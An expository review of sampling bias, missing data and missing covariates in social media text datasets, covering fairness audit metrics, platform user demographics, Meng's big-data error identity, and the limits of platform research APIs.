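# Sampling bias and missing variables in social media text datasets: effects on fairness audits and generalisation

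## What a social media dataset records and what it leaves out

Researchers use social media posts to study public opinion, track illness and train classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "abusive" and "acceptable". The posts are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they are rarely a random sample of any population. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the people or posts in a dataset and the target population, which is the people or posts that a researcher wants to describe or a developer wants to serve. It comes from how those people or posts entered the dataset. Most social media datasets also have few covariates, which are recorded variables about an author or a post, such as age, race, place or date, other than the outcome under study. Sampling bias and missing covariates both affect generalisability, the degree to which a result or a model's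 performance holds outside the dataset, and fairness audits, which measure whether a system treats groups of people unequally.

### From a population to a dataset

In *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse*, Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe 22 million posts about the 2024 US presidential election, collected from X (formerly Twitter) between 1 May and 31 July. They used a scraper, a program that reads web pages automatically, to find posts containing any of more than forty keywords, including "Joe Biden", "MAGA" and "Green Party". Each entry has the post's text, time and language, the author's account details, any hashtags and links, and counts of replies, reposts, likes and views. One field gives a location, which may be the post's or the author's.

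The dataset has no field for the author's age, race or sex, and it includes very little of the conversation around a post. The entry for a reply gives the ID of the post it answers but not that post's text, which is elsewhere in the dataset only if the earlier post also contained a keyword. Someone who reads "Biden would never do that" may be unable to find out what "that" was.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the error framework of survey research to social media data. The five steps below condense its account of how such a dataset is produced, using the example of a researcher who wants to know what American voters thought of the candidates.

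1. **The population.** Everyone eligible to vote in the United States.
2. **Platform users.** Only some voters have an account on X. Sen and colleagues call the mismatch platform coverage error. It runs in both directions, since bots, businesses and people who cannot vote in the United States have accounts too.
3. **People who post.** Some users only read, and some keep quiet because they expect a hostile reception. In the data, a voter who never writes about the election looks exactly like a voter with no account.
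4. **Posts the platform releases.** Platforms delete posts, suspend accounts and restrict the research interface (API), the channel through which they let researchers query their data. Balasubramanian and colleagues worked through the ordinary website instead, where each of their accounts could retrieve about 2,300 posts an hour.
5. **Posts the researcher keeps.** Here the keyword list decides. The election list contains "conservative" but neither "liberal" nor "progressive", so a post that complains about liberals got in only if it also matched some other term.

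Filtering and anonymising posts before release can remove a lot of information. For *BluePrint*, Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) collected posts about the 2025 Canadian federal election from Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X. They kept only posts in English, which excluded those in French, one of Canada's official languages, and dropped users with fewer than two English posts. To protect privacy, they then replaced exact times with a rank order and gave each user a new pseudonym in every thread. These choices are defensible for training and testing simulated users, which was the dataset's purpose. But because the pseudonyms change, nobody who downloads the data can tell whether two threads involve the same person, or count how much any one person wrote in total.

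Missingness refers to all of these absences and the processes that cause them, and it helps to distinguish three kinds. People are missing when they have no account or never post. Posts are missing when a platform withholds them or a filter leaves them out, and an author whose posts are all missing is missing too. Variables are missing when the dataset includes a post but lacks some fact about it or its author.

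A missing variable also hides the other two losses. If the election dataset recorded age, a researcher could compare its age distribution with the census, see which ages were underrepresented, and reweight the sample so that its groups had the same shares as in the target population (post-stratification). Without age, the researcher cannot detect the shortfall or correct it this way. The problem extends beyond social media. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, report that demographic data are largely unavailable to algorithm auditors, which they attribute to privacy law, cost, and company lawyers who advise against asking for such data unless the law requires it.

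### Three kinds of missingness

How much harm missing data do depends on why they are missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes a scheme, proposed by the statistician Donald Rubin in 1976, that classifies missing data by what their probability of being missing depends on. Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if that probability is the same for every case. They are missing at random (MAR), a misleading name, if the probability varies only with variables that the dataset records. They are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability still depends on something unrecorded after accounting for the recorded variables. Often this is the missing value itself, as when high earners decline to state their income.

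Twitter's sampled stream, which delivered about 1% of all public tweets as they appeared, comes close to missing completely at random (MCAR). Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) note in *Variation across Scales* that researchers may treat it as representative of activity on the platform, although earlier work had identified ways users might tamper with it. However, the stream samples posts rather than people, so frequent posters are more likely to appear in it. If each post is selected independently with probability *p*, an author of *k* posts appears in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1%, someone who posts once has a 1% chance of appearing, and someone who posts a hundred times has a 63% chance.

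The same paper has a good example of MAR. Twitter's filtered stream delivered up to 50 tweets a second that matched a researcher's keywords and dropped any further matches. Wu and colleagues tracked 25 keywords related to cyberbullying for two weeks in October 2019, using both a single connection and a set of eight that divided up the keywords and languages so that hardly any tweets exceeded the limit. The eight connections collected 114.5 million tweets and the single one 60.4 million. The share that the single connection collected fell from 78% at 08:00 UTC to 41% at 15:00, probably because more people were tweeting then.

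Wu and colleagues describe these tweets as "not missing at random", but they mean only that the loss was uneven. In Rubin's terms, the tweets are missing at random (MAR) given the time, so long as tweets from the same hour were equally likely to be dropped whatever they contained. Because every tweet has a timestamp and the platform reported how many it had dropped, a researcher can weight each tweet from 08:00 by 1/0.78 (about 1.3) and each tweet from 15:00 by 1/0.41 (about 2.4).

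Without weighting, data loss that varies by time of day can affect some groups more than others. In a second dataset, of tweets with YouTube links, nearly half of the Japanese and Korean tweets came in the local evening, when the limit removed the largest share of tweets. The single connection kept 89.0% of Japanese and Korean tweets, compared with 92.9% of tweets in other languages.

Deletion is the clearest MNAR case. In October 2021, Elmas tried to re-collect tweets that an archive had saved as they were posted (*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, 2023). Only 15% of the tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory were still available, compared with 61% of a random control set. Account suspensions were the main cause of loss across the study's datasets. Whether a tweet survived depended on what it said and who wrote it. A researcher who started collecting in October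 2021 without the archive would have had only the surviving tweets, and no recorded variable for weighting them to correct for the loss.

If data are missing completely at random (MCAR), the remaining cases give unbiased but less precise estimates. If they are missing at random (MAR), weighting or imputation (filling in missing values from recorded ones) can remove the bias, provided that the dataset includes the variables that determined which data were lost. If they are missing not at random (MNAR), the data alone are not enough. The textbook section *MCAR, MAR, MNAR* recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher varies the assumptions about the missing values and reports the range of conclusions. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) derives conditions under which a researcher can still recover estimates from MNAR data, given an explicit model of why the data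 are missing. It also questions whether Rubin's categories are much use, since anyone able to sort a problem into one of them must already have such a model. That criticism is fair, but the categories are still useful for stating what a researcher has assumed.

Whether data are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR) has to be assumed, because both can produce identical data. *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019) took users' ages from their profile descriptions. Of the 3,981 users the study classed as likely depressed, 20.6% stated an age, compared with 5% (239) of the 4,789 controls. The median stated age was 17 in the depressed group and 19 among the controls. Depressed users may really be younger, in which case age could be MAR given the depression label. Or young depressed users may be more willing than older ones to state their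 age, in which case whether an age is missing depends on the age itself, making it MNAR. The profiles fit both explanations equally well, and only outside information, such as a survey of the users who stated no age, could decide between them.

### Measuring unequal treatment

To compare groups, an auditor needs a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that is a legally or ethically suspect basis for unequal treatment. The auditor also needs a group label for each author, the recorded or inferred value of that attribute. In the invented example below, a classifier has flagged some of 1,200 posts as abusive, and the auditor knows which posts are abusive and which of two groups each author belongs to.

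| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| of which flagged | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Acceptable posts | 900 | 160 | 1,060 |
| of which flagged | 90 | 32 | 122 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 17% | 28% | 18.8% |
| True-positive rate (abusive posts flagged) | 80% | 60% | 74.3% |
| False-positive rate (acceptable posts flagged) | 10% | 20% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 76% | 86.8% |

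A disparity is a difference between groups in an outcome or an error rate. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives the usual definitions in one place:

- The demographic parity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest share of posts flagged, here 28% − 17% = 11 percentage points.
- The equalised odds gap is the larger of two differences, one in true-positive rates (20 points) and one in false-positive rates (10 points), so here it is 20 points.
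- Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest, here 76%.

Tomar computes these only for groups with at least 25 cases, since rates from smaller groups are too unstable to compare.

A perfect classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still violate demographic parity. If 10% of posts in group A and 20% in group B are abusive, a classifier that made no mistakes would flag exactly those shares, giving a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points and an equalised odds gap of zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced equalised odds, presents this as an advantage, since the criterion lets predictions differ between groups only when the true outcomes differ.

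Real classifiers make mistakes, which makes a gap between groups harder to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose underlying data differ. A gap is a reason to investigate further, but it does not by itself prove that the model is at fault.

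If the group labels are missing, only the right-hand column remains. The auditor can see that the classifier is 86.8% accurate but cannot tell that it flags one in five of group B's acceptable posts.

### Why the same gaps threaten fairness and generalisability

Suppose next that the dataset includes the labels but has the groups in the wrong proportions. Group B wrote a sixth of the posts in the table. If it writes half of the posts in the target population, and the classifier's performance within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 86.8% to 82.5%. Researchers call this subpopulation shift, meaning that the groups' shares change while the relations within each group stay the same. It makes the overall accuracy figure misleading but doesn't affect the three fairness measures, because each compares rates calculated within groups.

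Missing posts within a group cause worse errors. Suppose the keyword filter missed 200 acceptable posts by group B, on subjects not on its list, and none by group A, and that the classifier would have flagged none of the 200. Group B's false-positive rate over all its posts is then 32 out of 360, or 8.9%, slightly lower than group A's. The audit reported a 10-point disparity against group B that does not exist in the target population. The omission also made the classifier look less accurate than it is. With other numbers, it could as easily have hidden a real disparity.

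Pfohl and colleagues work out when a model's probabilities stay correct despite this kind of selection. An ideal model gives each post its true probability of being abusive, given its text and its author's group. If inclusion in the dataset depended only on the text, or only on the group, those probabilities stay correct in the full population, though error rates can still change, as they did above. If inclusion depended on whether the post was abusive, as happens when moderators delete abuse before the researcher collects the data, they are generally wrong in the full population. Comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless the auditor states, and can defend, an assumption about how the selection worked. A real classifier is at a further disadvantage because it was not trained on the kinds of text that the filter removed entirely.

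### Claims about posts and claims about people

All of this depends on the target population. If nine users each write one post in favour of a candidate and a tenth writes 91 against, 91% of the posts are hostile but only 10% of the users are. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper that reported the first as a finding about voters would be badly wrong. Sen and colleagues make the general point that researchers who count posts cannot treat them as independent reports from an equal number of people.

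Platform data can support a claim about posts more easily than a claim about users, and a claim about the wider public is the hardest to support. *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026) builds indicators of belonging, trust and well-being for European regions from geolocated tweets (those with a place attached), and interprets them as what geolocated Twitter users in each region express, not as what its residents feel. This narrower interpretation still leaves some problems. If hard times in a region change who tweets there, or who is willing to voice trust in public, the indicator will change even though nobody's attitude has, and a comparison between two regions will reflect differences in who was speaking.

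## Who uses a platform, who posts, and why more data does not help

Researchers can measure how far a platform's users differ from a country's adults by surveying adults about which platforms they use. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults on this question between 30 January and 18 June 2026. The table shows the percentage of each group who said they ever use each platform.

| | YouTube | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok | Reddit | X |
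|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 84 | 70 | 51 | 37 | 25 | 18 |
| Ages 18–29 | 95 | 69 | 79 | 65 | 40 | 31 |
| Ages 30–49 | 91 | 78 | 64 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Ages 50–64 | 85 | 71 | 41 | 31 | 18 | 17 |
| Ages 65 and over | 65 | 59 | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| White | 83 | 71 | 46 | 30 | 25 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 85 | 70 | 60 | 53 | 19 | 20 |
| Black | 84 | 68 | 55 | 51 | 26 | 25 |
| Asian | 95 | 70 | 69 | 37 | 43 | 27 |
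| High school or less | 77 | 67 | 42 | 43 | 12 | 14 |
| Some college | 87 | 74 | 52 | 42 | 27 | 20 |
| College graduate | 90 | 70 | 59 | 28 | 36 | 22 |
| Republican or leaning so | 84 | 74 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 20 |
| Democratic or leaning so | 86 | 68 | 56 | 42 | 32 | 19 |

The survey's overall margin of error is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, and figures for single groups are less precise, but many of the gaps between groups are far too large for that to matter. Adults under 30 are more than six times as likely to use Reddit as those aged 65 and over. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people with no more than a high school education, but much less likely to use TikTok. A researcher who ran the same search on both platforms would therefore be sampling different populations.

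The profiles of platforms' users change quickly. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report that 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X in 2023, compared with 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in 2025. The 2026 survey found almost no difference between the parties. Adjusting X posts from 2025 using the 2023 figures would have lowered the weight given to Democrats when it should have been raised.

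"Ever use" is also a loose measure, because it counts people who look at a platform twice a year. In the 2026 survey, 23% of men and 14% of women said they ever use X, so about 62% of its adult users are men. Gottfried and Park also report a 2025 survey in which 15% of men and 6% of women visited X every day. About 71% of daily users are therefore men, which is even further from the share of men in the population.

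Figures from one country are a poor guide to another. *Social Media zwischen Wachstum und Sättigung* (Tippelt, 2025) reports on a German survey of 2,512 people aged 14 and over, conducted for the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF. It found that 40% use Instagram, 31% Facebook, 20% TikTok and 8% X. These percentages are lower than Pew's because the survey asked about weekly use. The age pattern also differs. Only 26% of Germans under 30 use Facebook every week, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49, whereas the two youngest groups in the United States are much closer (69% and 78%). X reaches 13% of Germans under 30 and 3% of those aged 70 and over, so it is very weak evidence of German opinion.

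### Most users write little or nothing

Many people who use social media do not post on it. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports a survey of 7,533 adults by Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator. It found that 89% of adult internet users are on at least one social media platform, but only 49% of those users actively post, share or comment. A dataset of British posts can therefore include fewer than half of the country's adult internet users. The 49% figure is down from 61% in 2024, though Ofcom treats the decline as indicative because it changed its survey method.

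Those who do post differ widely in how much they write. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, asked a representative panel of US adults for their Twitter handles and counted the tweets of 2,791 of them. The most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets, and the median user wrote two a month. Twitter has since been sold, so the exact shares have probably changed.

An average over posts is less precise when a small group writes most of them. Suppose 1,000 people post, the most active 100 write 80% of the posts in equal amounts, and the other 900 write the remaining 20%, also in equal amounts. If each person always expresses the same opinion, an average over posts is about as precise as one over 155 people who each post equally often. (The figure is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of posts.) Collecting another million posts from the same 1,000 people in the same proportions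 does not make the average more precise.

Fairness audits have the same weakness. For example, 25 posts from three people could meet Tomar's minimum of 25 cases per group. If one of them habitually uses a word that a classifier mistakes for abuse, the group's false-positive rate will largely reflect that person's posts. An auditor who knows which posts share an author can spot this by counting authors as well as posts.

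Baqir (2025), in *Unveiling the drivers of active participation in social media discourse*, observes that research on online debate has focused on what users actively do, and adds data on what they view to measure how common active participation is. Most published datasets have no such data. A view count records how many times people saw a post, but not who they were or whether they agreed with it.

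### Who joins a particular debate

People also choose which topics to post about. In *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023) define participation bias as a difference in make-up between the people who discuss a topic and the platform's users as a whole. They estimated it for tweets about gun control in 2019, without trying to identify any individual's party.

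Their method infers the party mix of a debate's participants from the opinions they express. In a 2019 poll, 86% of Democratic men and 92% of Democratic women said that controlling gun violence was more important than protecting gun rights, as did 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women. Averaging the figures for men and women gives 89% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans. Twitter's users were 60% Democratic and 35% Republican, so if typical users joined the debate, about 65% of the partisans in it should favour control. If only 56% do, the partisans must be evenly split between the parties, since 56 is the midpoint of 89 and 23.

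The full model does this for four groups and eight poll questions at once. It starts from Twitter's known make-up and estimates the mix of participants that best explains the opinions observed. To measure those opinions, Pokhriyal and colleagues collected about three million tweets by keyword and kept those in English from users in the United States. They used hashtags to label some tweets as for or against, trained a classifier on these to score the others, and averaged the scores for each user.

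The model estimated that 59% of the participants were Republican and 41% Democratic, and that 53% were men, although Twitter had equal numbers of men and women. If the model is right, correcting the gun tweets using the platform's overall demographics would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

The estimate assumes that Republicans who tweet about guns hold the same views as Republicans who answer polls. That is easy to doubt, because people who argue about a subject in public are probably more committed than the rest of their party. If only 10% of the Republicans in the debate favoured control, instead of 23%, then 56% support would imply 58% Democrats, not 50%. The model would have overestimated the share of Republicans because those in the debate held stronger views than those in the polls.

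A weak classifier could push the result the same way. The procedure allows for the classifier's mistakes by moving every score towards 50%, and moves it further when the classifier makes more mistakes. On the question above, an even split implies 41% Democrats regardless of who was tweeting. The other seven questions could push the result in either direction.

In simulations, the model's estimates were off by about three percentage points on average. But Pokhriyal and colleagues built their simulated users to satisfy the doubtful assumption, so this shows that the arithmetic works but does not test the assumption. The result for sex has some independent support, because software that infers sex from users' profiles put men at 57% of participants. The more striking result, for party, has only indirect support, such as a 2019 Pew poll in which Republicans were 3.4 times as likely as Democrats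 to say that they visited websites about guns. Pokhriyal and colleagues ask for more validation. Their method also needs a survey on the same topic, as Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* acknowledges, so it can put tweets in context but cannot replace the poll.

### Accounts that are not one person

The discussion so far assumes that each account represents one person. Many accounts belong to companies, campaigns and newspapers, some people run several, and software runs others. Estimates of the automated share depend heavily on the definition. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) classified between 9% and 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts as bots. Twitter told its investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to. Meta put fake accounts at about 3% of Facebook's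 monthly users at the end of 2024. These figures do not contradict one another, because an automated account, such as a weather service, need not be fake, and a person can run a fake account by hand.

In a dataset of posts, a group's share of the posts matters more than its share of the accounts. If 10% of accounts are automated and each posts five times as often as a human user, the automated accounts write about 36% of the posts.

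All three estimates predate the latest language models or take little account of them, and automated accounts that write like people are harder to count. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had been using accounts there to post AI-written comments. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, sometimes posing as an abuse survivor or a counsellor. A dataset collected from the forum during those months would have listed them as ordinary users.

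Researchers usually try to remove bots and organisations' accounts before analysis, though this has drawbacks. Pokhriyal and colleagues dropped tweets from bots and from verified accounts, which at the time belonged mostly to news media and other prominent bodies. Excluding verified accounts would work badly now because X has sold its verification badge since it changed owners. The filter would remove private individuals who pay for the badge and keep organisations that do not.

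### Why a larger dataset can be just as wrong

It is tempting to think that sheer size makes up for all this. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) exactly why it doesn't. His identity concerns the average of some quantity in a population of *N* people, estimated from a dataset that includes *n* of them:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

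The error is the dataset's average minus the population's. The first term, *ρ*, is the correlation between the quantity and being in the dataset, coded as 1 for people who are included and 0 for those who are not. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The last term, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, which measures how much people differ.

The identity follows from the definitions and requires no assumption about how people came to be included. The dataset's average differs from the population's by the covariance between inclusion and the quantity, divided by the share of people included, *n*/*N*. That covariance equals *ρ* times the standard deviations of inclusion and the quantity. Inclusion is 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, so its standard deviation is √((*n*/*N*)(1 − *n*/*N*)), which gives the formula.

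Suppose a country has 260 million adults, half of whom support some policy, and a researcher has one opinion each from 2.6 million of those adults. For an evenly split yes-or-no opinion, *σ* is 0.5. Let *ρ* be 0.005, which looks negligible. Since (*N* − *n*)/*n* is 99 and its square root is about 9.95, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so its typical error is about the same as the error from 2.6 million opinions.

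A small difference in inclusion rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, the dataset includes 1.05% of the policy's supporters and 0.95% of its opponents, so it shows 52.5% support instead of 50%. Nobody could notice this difference in inclusion rates by looking at the data, and it is far smaller than the differences in platform use in Pew's table. Correlations of this size occur in practice. Meng compared a large online survey with the 2016 US presidential election result and found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump.

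If *ρ* stays the same, the error shrinks as *n* grows, but in practice *ρ* often grows too. A researcher who gathers twice as much data in the same way will tend to include 2.1% of supporters and 1.9% of opponents, and the estimate will still be 52.5%. For 2.6 million responses, the usual formula for a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of 0.06 points, about a fortieth of the actual error. Doubling the data narrows this margin without making the estimate more accurate.

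Random sampling avoids the problem because it makes *ρ* tiny. Chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√*N*, or 0.00006 for 260 million people. Weighting can reduce *ρ* when the dataset records the variables that drive inclusion. The identity cannot be used to correct the bias, because calculating *ρ* requires the true average, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

### The surveys that overcounted the vaccinated

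The true average was known for Covid-19 vaccination, which is rare, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of people who had received a dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys. Delphi-Facebook, run by Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, invited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse received about 75,000 every two weeks, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos received about 1,000 per round.

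In May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. The Axios–Ipsos poll, by far the smallest of the three, stayed close to the CDC's figures. A random sample with a typical error of 17 points would contain only eight or nine people, and Bradley and colleagues conclude that Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses were no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

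Delphi-Facebook invited a random sample of Facebook's active users, so its error came from who those users were and, above all, from which of them replied, roughly one in a hundred. Its weights adjusted for age and sex but not for education or race. That omission explains only part of the error, because Household Pulse did weight for education and race and was still off by 14 points. People willing to answer a survey about the pandemic were evidently more willing to be vaccinated, even among people of the same age, race and schooling.

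No survey entirely avoids the risk that answering depends on a person's opinions. Pew's 2025 platform survey had a response rate of 29%, and Pew weighted the answers to match census figures. But the survey began with a random sample of home addresses, sent paid reminders, and accepted answers by web, post and telephone, which all make answering depend less on opinions. A keyword search of X has no comparable way to follow up with people who did not post.

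### Questions that do not need a representative sample

Reinhart and Tibshirani, two members of the Delphi team, think the concern with representativeness is overdone. In *Big Data, Big Problems* (2021), their reply to Bradley and colleagues, they argue that Meng's framework judges a survey only by how well it estimates a single population average and ignores errors in people's answers. They say their survey was meant to follow changes over time and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays constant. That is a fair account of what large datasets are good for, but the condition is hard to meet. Delphi-Facebook's error was small in January 2021, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated, but had reached 17 points by May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level.

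The epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argue in *Why representativeness should be avoided* that a study of cause and effect does better to control its comparisons than to mirror a population. For example, the classic study linking smoking to lung cancer used British doctors, who are not representative of the population, but tobacco damages their lungs much as it damages anyone else's. The results of an experiment that randomly assigns users to see different versions of a post can similarly generalise to a wider population, as long as the effect does not differ much between that population and the participants.

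A sample of posts can show a false association between two traits when both affect who posts. Suppose half of a population is anxious, half holds extreme views, the two traits are independent, and people post only if they have at least one of them. Every poster who is not anxious then holds extreme views, but only half of the anxious posters do, so anxiety would seem to make people more moderate.

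Representativeness also matters little for questions about whether something exists. One post is enough to show that a slang term is in use or that a rumour has started. Research about the platform itself, such as how fast a rumour spreads on X, needs a good sample of X's posts but not of the public. But estimates of prevalence, the share of posts or people in a population with some property, depend directly on who was included in the sample.

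In a fairness audit, a single example, however the auditor found it, is enough to prove that a classifier flags a harmless greeting in some dialect as abusive. To measure how often the classifier makes such mistakes, and whether it makes them more often for one group than another, the auditor needs to know how the posts were chosen.

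## What platforms withhold from researchers and what disappears

Researchers who collect posts through a platform's research interface (API) get only what the company chooses to release. Twitter is a well-documented case because for some years it sold a complete feed of public tweets, which researchers could compare with its two free feeds, the 1% random sample and the filtered stream of tweets matching a search.

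*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared the results of one search on Twitter's filtered stream and its complete feed over four weeks from 14 December 2011. The search covered hashtags about Syria, tweets sent from in and around the country, and one user's account. The complete feed delivered 1,280,344 tweets and the filtered stream 528,592. On an average day the filtered stream had 43.5% of the matching tweets, and its share dropped when traffic about Syria spiked.

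Losing more than half of the tweets would do little harm if the loss were random. To test whether it was, Morstatter and colleagues picked five days and, for each day, drew 100 random samples from the complete feed, all the same size as that day's filtered collection. The random samples ranked the ten most popular hashtags very nearly as the complete feed did. The filtered stream's ranking was unreliable and sometimes ran opposite to the true one, though it was better for longer lists. Wu and colleagues later found that losses varied by hour, which suggests one cause, since a hashtag that peaks while the stream is over its limit loses more of its tweets than one that people use steadily.

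The random-sample feed did better than the filtered stream. *When is it Biased?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu, 2014) compared the random feed's tweets containing "syria" with the complete feed's over four hours in August 2013, and found that the random feed ranked hashtags about as accurately as true random samples did. The test was small, but it gave researchers a free way to check the filtered stream. If a hashtag's hourly trend in the filtered stream fell outside the range produced by resampling the random feed, the filtered stream was probably biased at that hour. The method worked only for hashtags popular enough to appear in a 1% sample.

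Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports prices from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. At the higher rate, the 114.5 million tweets that Wu and colleagues collected in two weeks would have taken more than nine years and cost about $570,000. Reddit introduced similar restrictions. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle, its main tool for studying public posts. Mimizuka and colleagues think platforms restricted access partly because users' posts are valuable as training data for language models.

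### What the new interfaces leave out

Article 40(12) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data. The DSA does not clearly define "publicly accessible", so the companies have largely decided for themselves what it covers.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what users see on Instagram and TikTok also reaches researchers. They ran two automated accounts, each set up as an adult man in Switzerland. One scrolled Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024 and followed American political accounts. The other scrolled TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election, and followed German political accounts. A language model rated each post's relevance to the subject under study, and the accounts liked the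 relevant ones, which influenced later recommendations. The software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours.

Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts through TikTok's and Meta's research APIs and found about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram posts. Searching for TikTok videos was easy because the API accepts the ID number in a video's web address. Meta's API uses its own IDs, so they had to match accounts by address and posts by caption, and check by hand 114 posts with blank or duplicated captions.

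One of Meta's rules excludes accounts with few followers. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the posts in their Instagram feed each version of the rule would remove.

| Minimum followers | Start of rule | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 11 November 2024 | 11.5% |
| 100 | 10 November 2025 | 2.5% |

The improvement is large, and anyone citing the 50% figure today should say that it predates the latest change. But the table does not fully explain that figure. Going by these dates, Meta had already lowered the minimum to 1,000 when Bekavac and Mayer did their lookups, and that rule removes only 11.5% of the posts. The rest of the loss may have come from a higher threshold that Meta applied to full downloads, rules excluding some posts, such as age-restricted ones, failed matches, or deletions in the months after the account saw the posts.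 Bekavac and Mayer could not separate these causes because the platforms give no reason when a post is missing.

The TikTok figure has a similar problem, because 23.3% of the TikTok posts were no longer online for anyone by 4 March 2025. Disappearance alone could therefore account for most of the 25% that the API did not return. Neither percentage measures how much the companies withhold from researchers but still show to the public.

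The percentages also come from only two accounts, both following politics around an election, when platforms may moderate more heavily than usual. Bekavac and Mayer argue that the accounts need not behave like real people, since the API's coverage of a post does not depend on who saw it. That is right for the posts in these two feeds, but another user's feed would contain different posts and could have a different gap. The 2.5% applies to posts that Instagram recommended, which probably come from larger accounts than posts in general. If so, the current rule excludes a larger share of all Instagram posts. It excludes people with small audiences, so a researcher studying a small linguistic or regional community may lose many of its members.

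Other rules exclude whole categories. TikTok's API leaves out creators in Canada. It also leaves out creators under 18, who made 0.64% of the posts in the test feed, so an audit that uses the API cannot measure how any system treats posts by minors. TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to reach researchers, and posts from new accounts on Meta's platforms can take up to four days. Researchers never get content that disappears sooner, such as live streams and Instagram's 24-hour Stories.

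Request limits restrict how much of a conversation researchers can collect, and so how much context the people who label the posts have. Meta allows 500,000 comments a week, but the ten most discussed posts in the test feeds had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each.

### Stripped metadata

Platforms withhold much of the metadata even for posts that researchers can retrieve. Bekavac and Mayer report that researchers get 17% of the fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends. The TikTok figure comes from other researchers, who in July 2023 counted 32 fields in TikTok's API and 186 on its website. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, for which Meta's API gave 100 of 236 fields.

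Which fields are missing matters more than how many, since many may be of no interest to anyone outside the company. Instagram's browser data include fields such as "integrity_review_decision", "sharing_friction_info" and "gen_ai_detection_method". Meta does not document them, but the names suggest that they record whether the company reviewed a post, made it harder to share, or identified it as AI-generated. Neither company's API includes them.

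A fairness audit of whether Instagram restricts one group's posts more than another's needs the author's group and the platform's decision, but the API supplies neither. The author's group is also hard to add from other sources. Meta forbids researchers to link its data with outside datasets without written approval, and TikTok forbids combining its data with outside information about individual users. These terms make it hard to fill in missing covariates by surveying users and matching their answers to their posts, which would otherwise be an obvious method.

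### Posts that disappear

Bekavac and Mayer found that political posts on TikTok disappeared faster than others, much as QAnon tweets had on Twitter. On 4 March 2025, 54% of the political posts in their feed were still online, compared with 79% of other posts.

"Political" may have a narrow meaning here. The instructions for the TikTok account asked the language model to rate how far each video supported one party, Alternative for Germany (AfD). If those ratings decided which posts counted as political, the 54% applies only to AfD-related videos. The sample is also small, since political posts made up 9.7% of the TikTok feed, or at most a few hundred posts. Still, the gap is wide enough to lower estimates of prevalence. Someone who collected the same feed on 4 March would have found that 6.8% of the posts were political instead of 9.7%.

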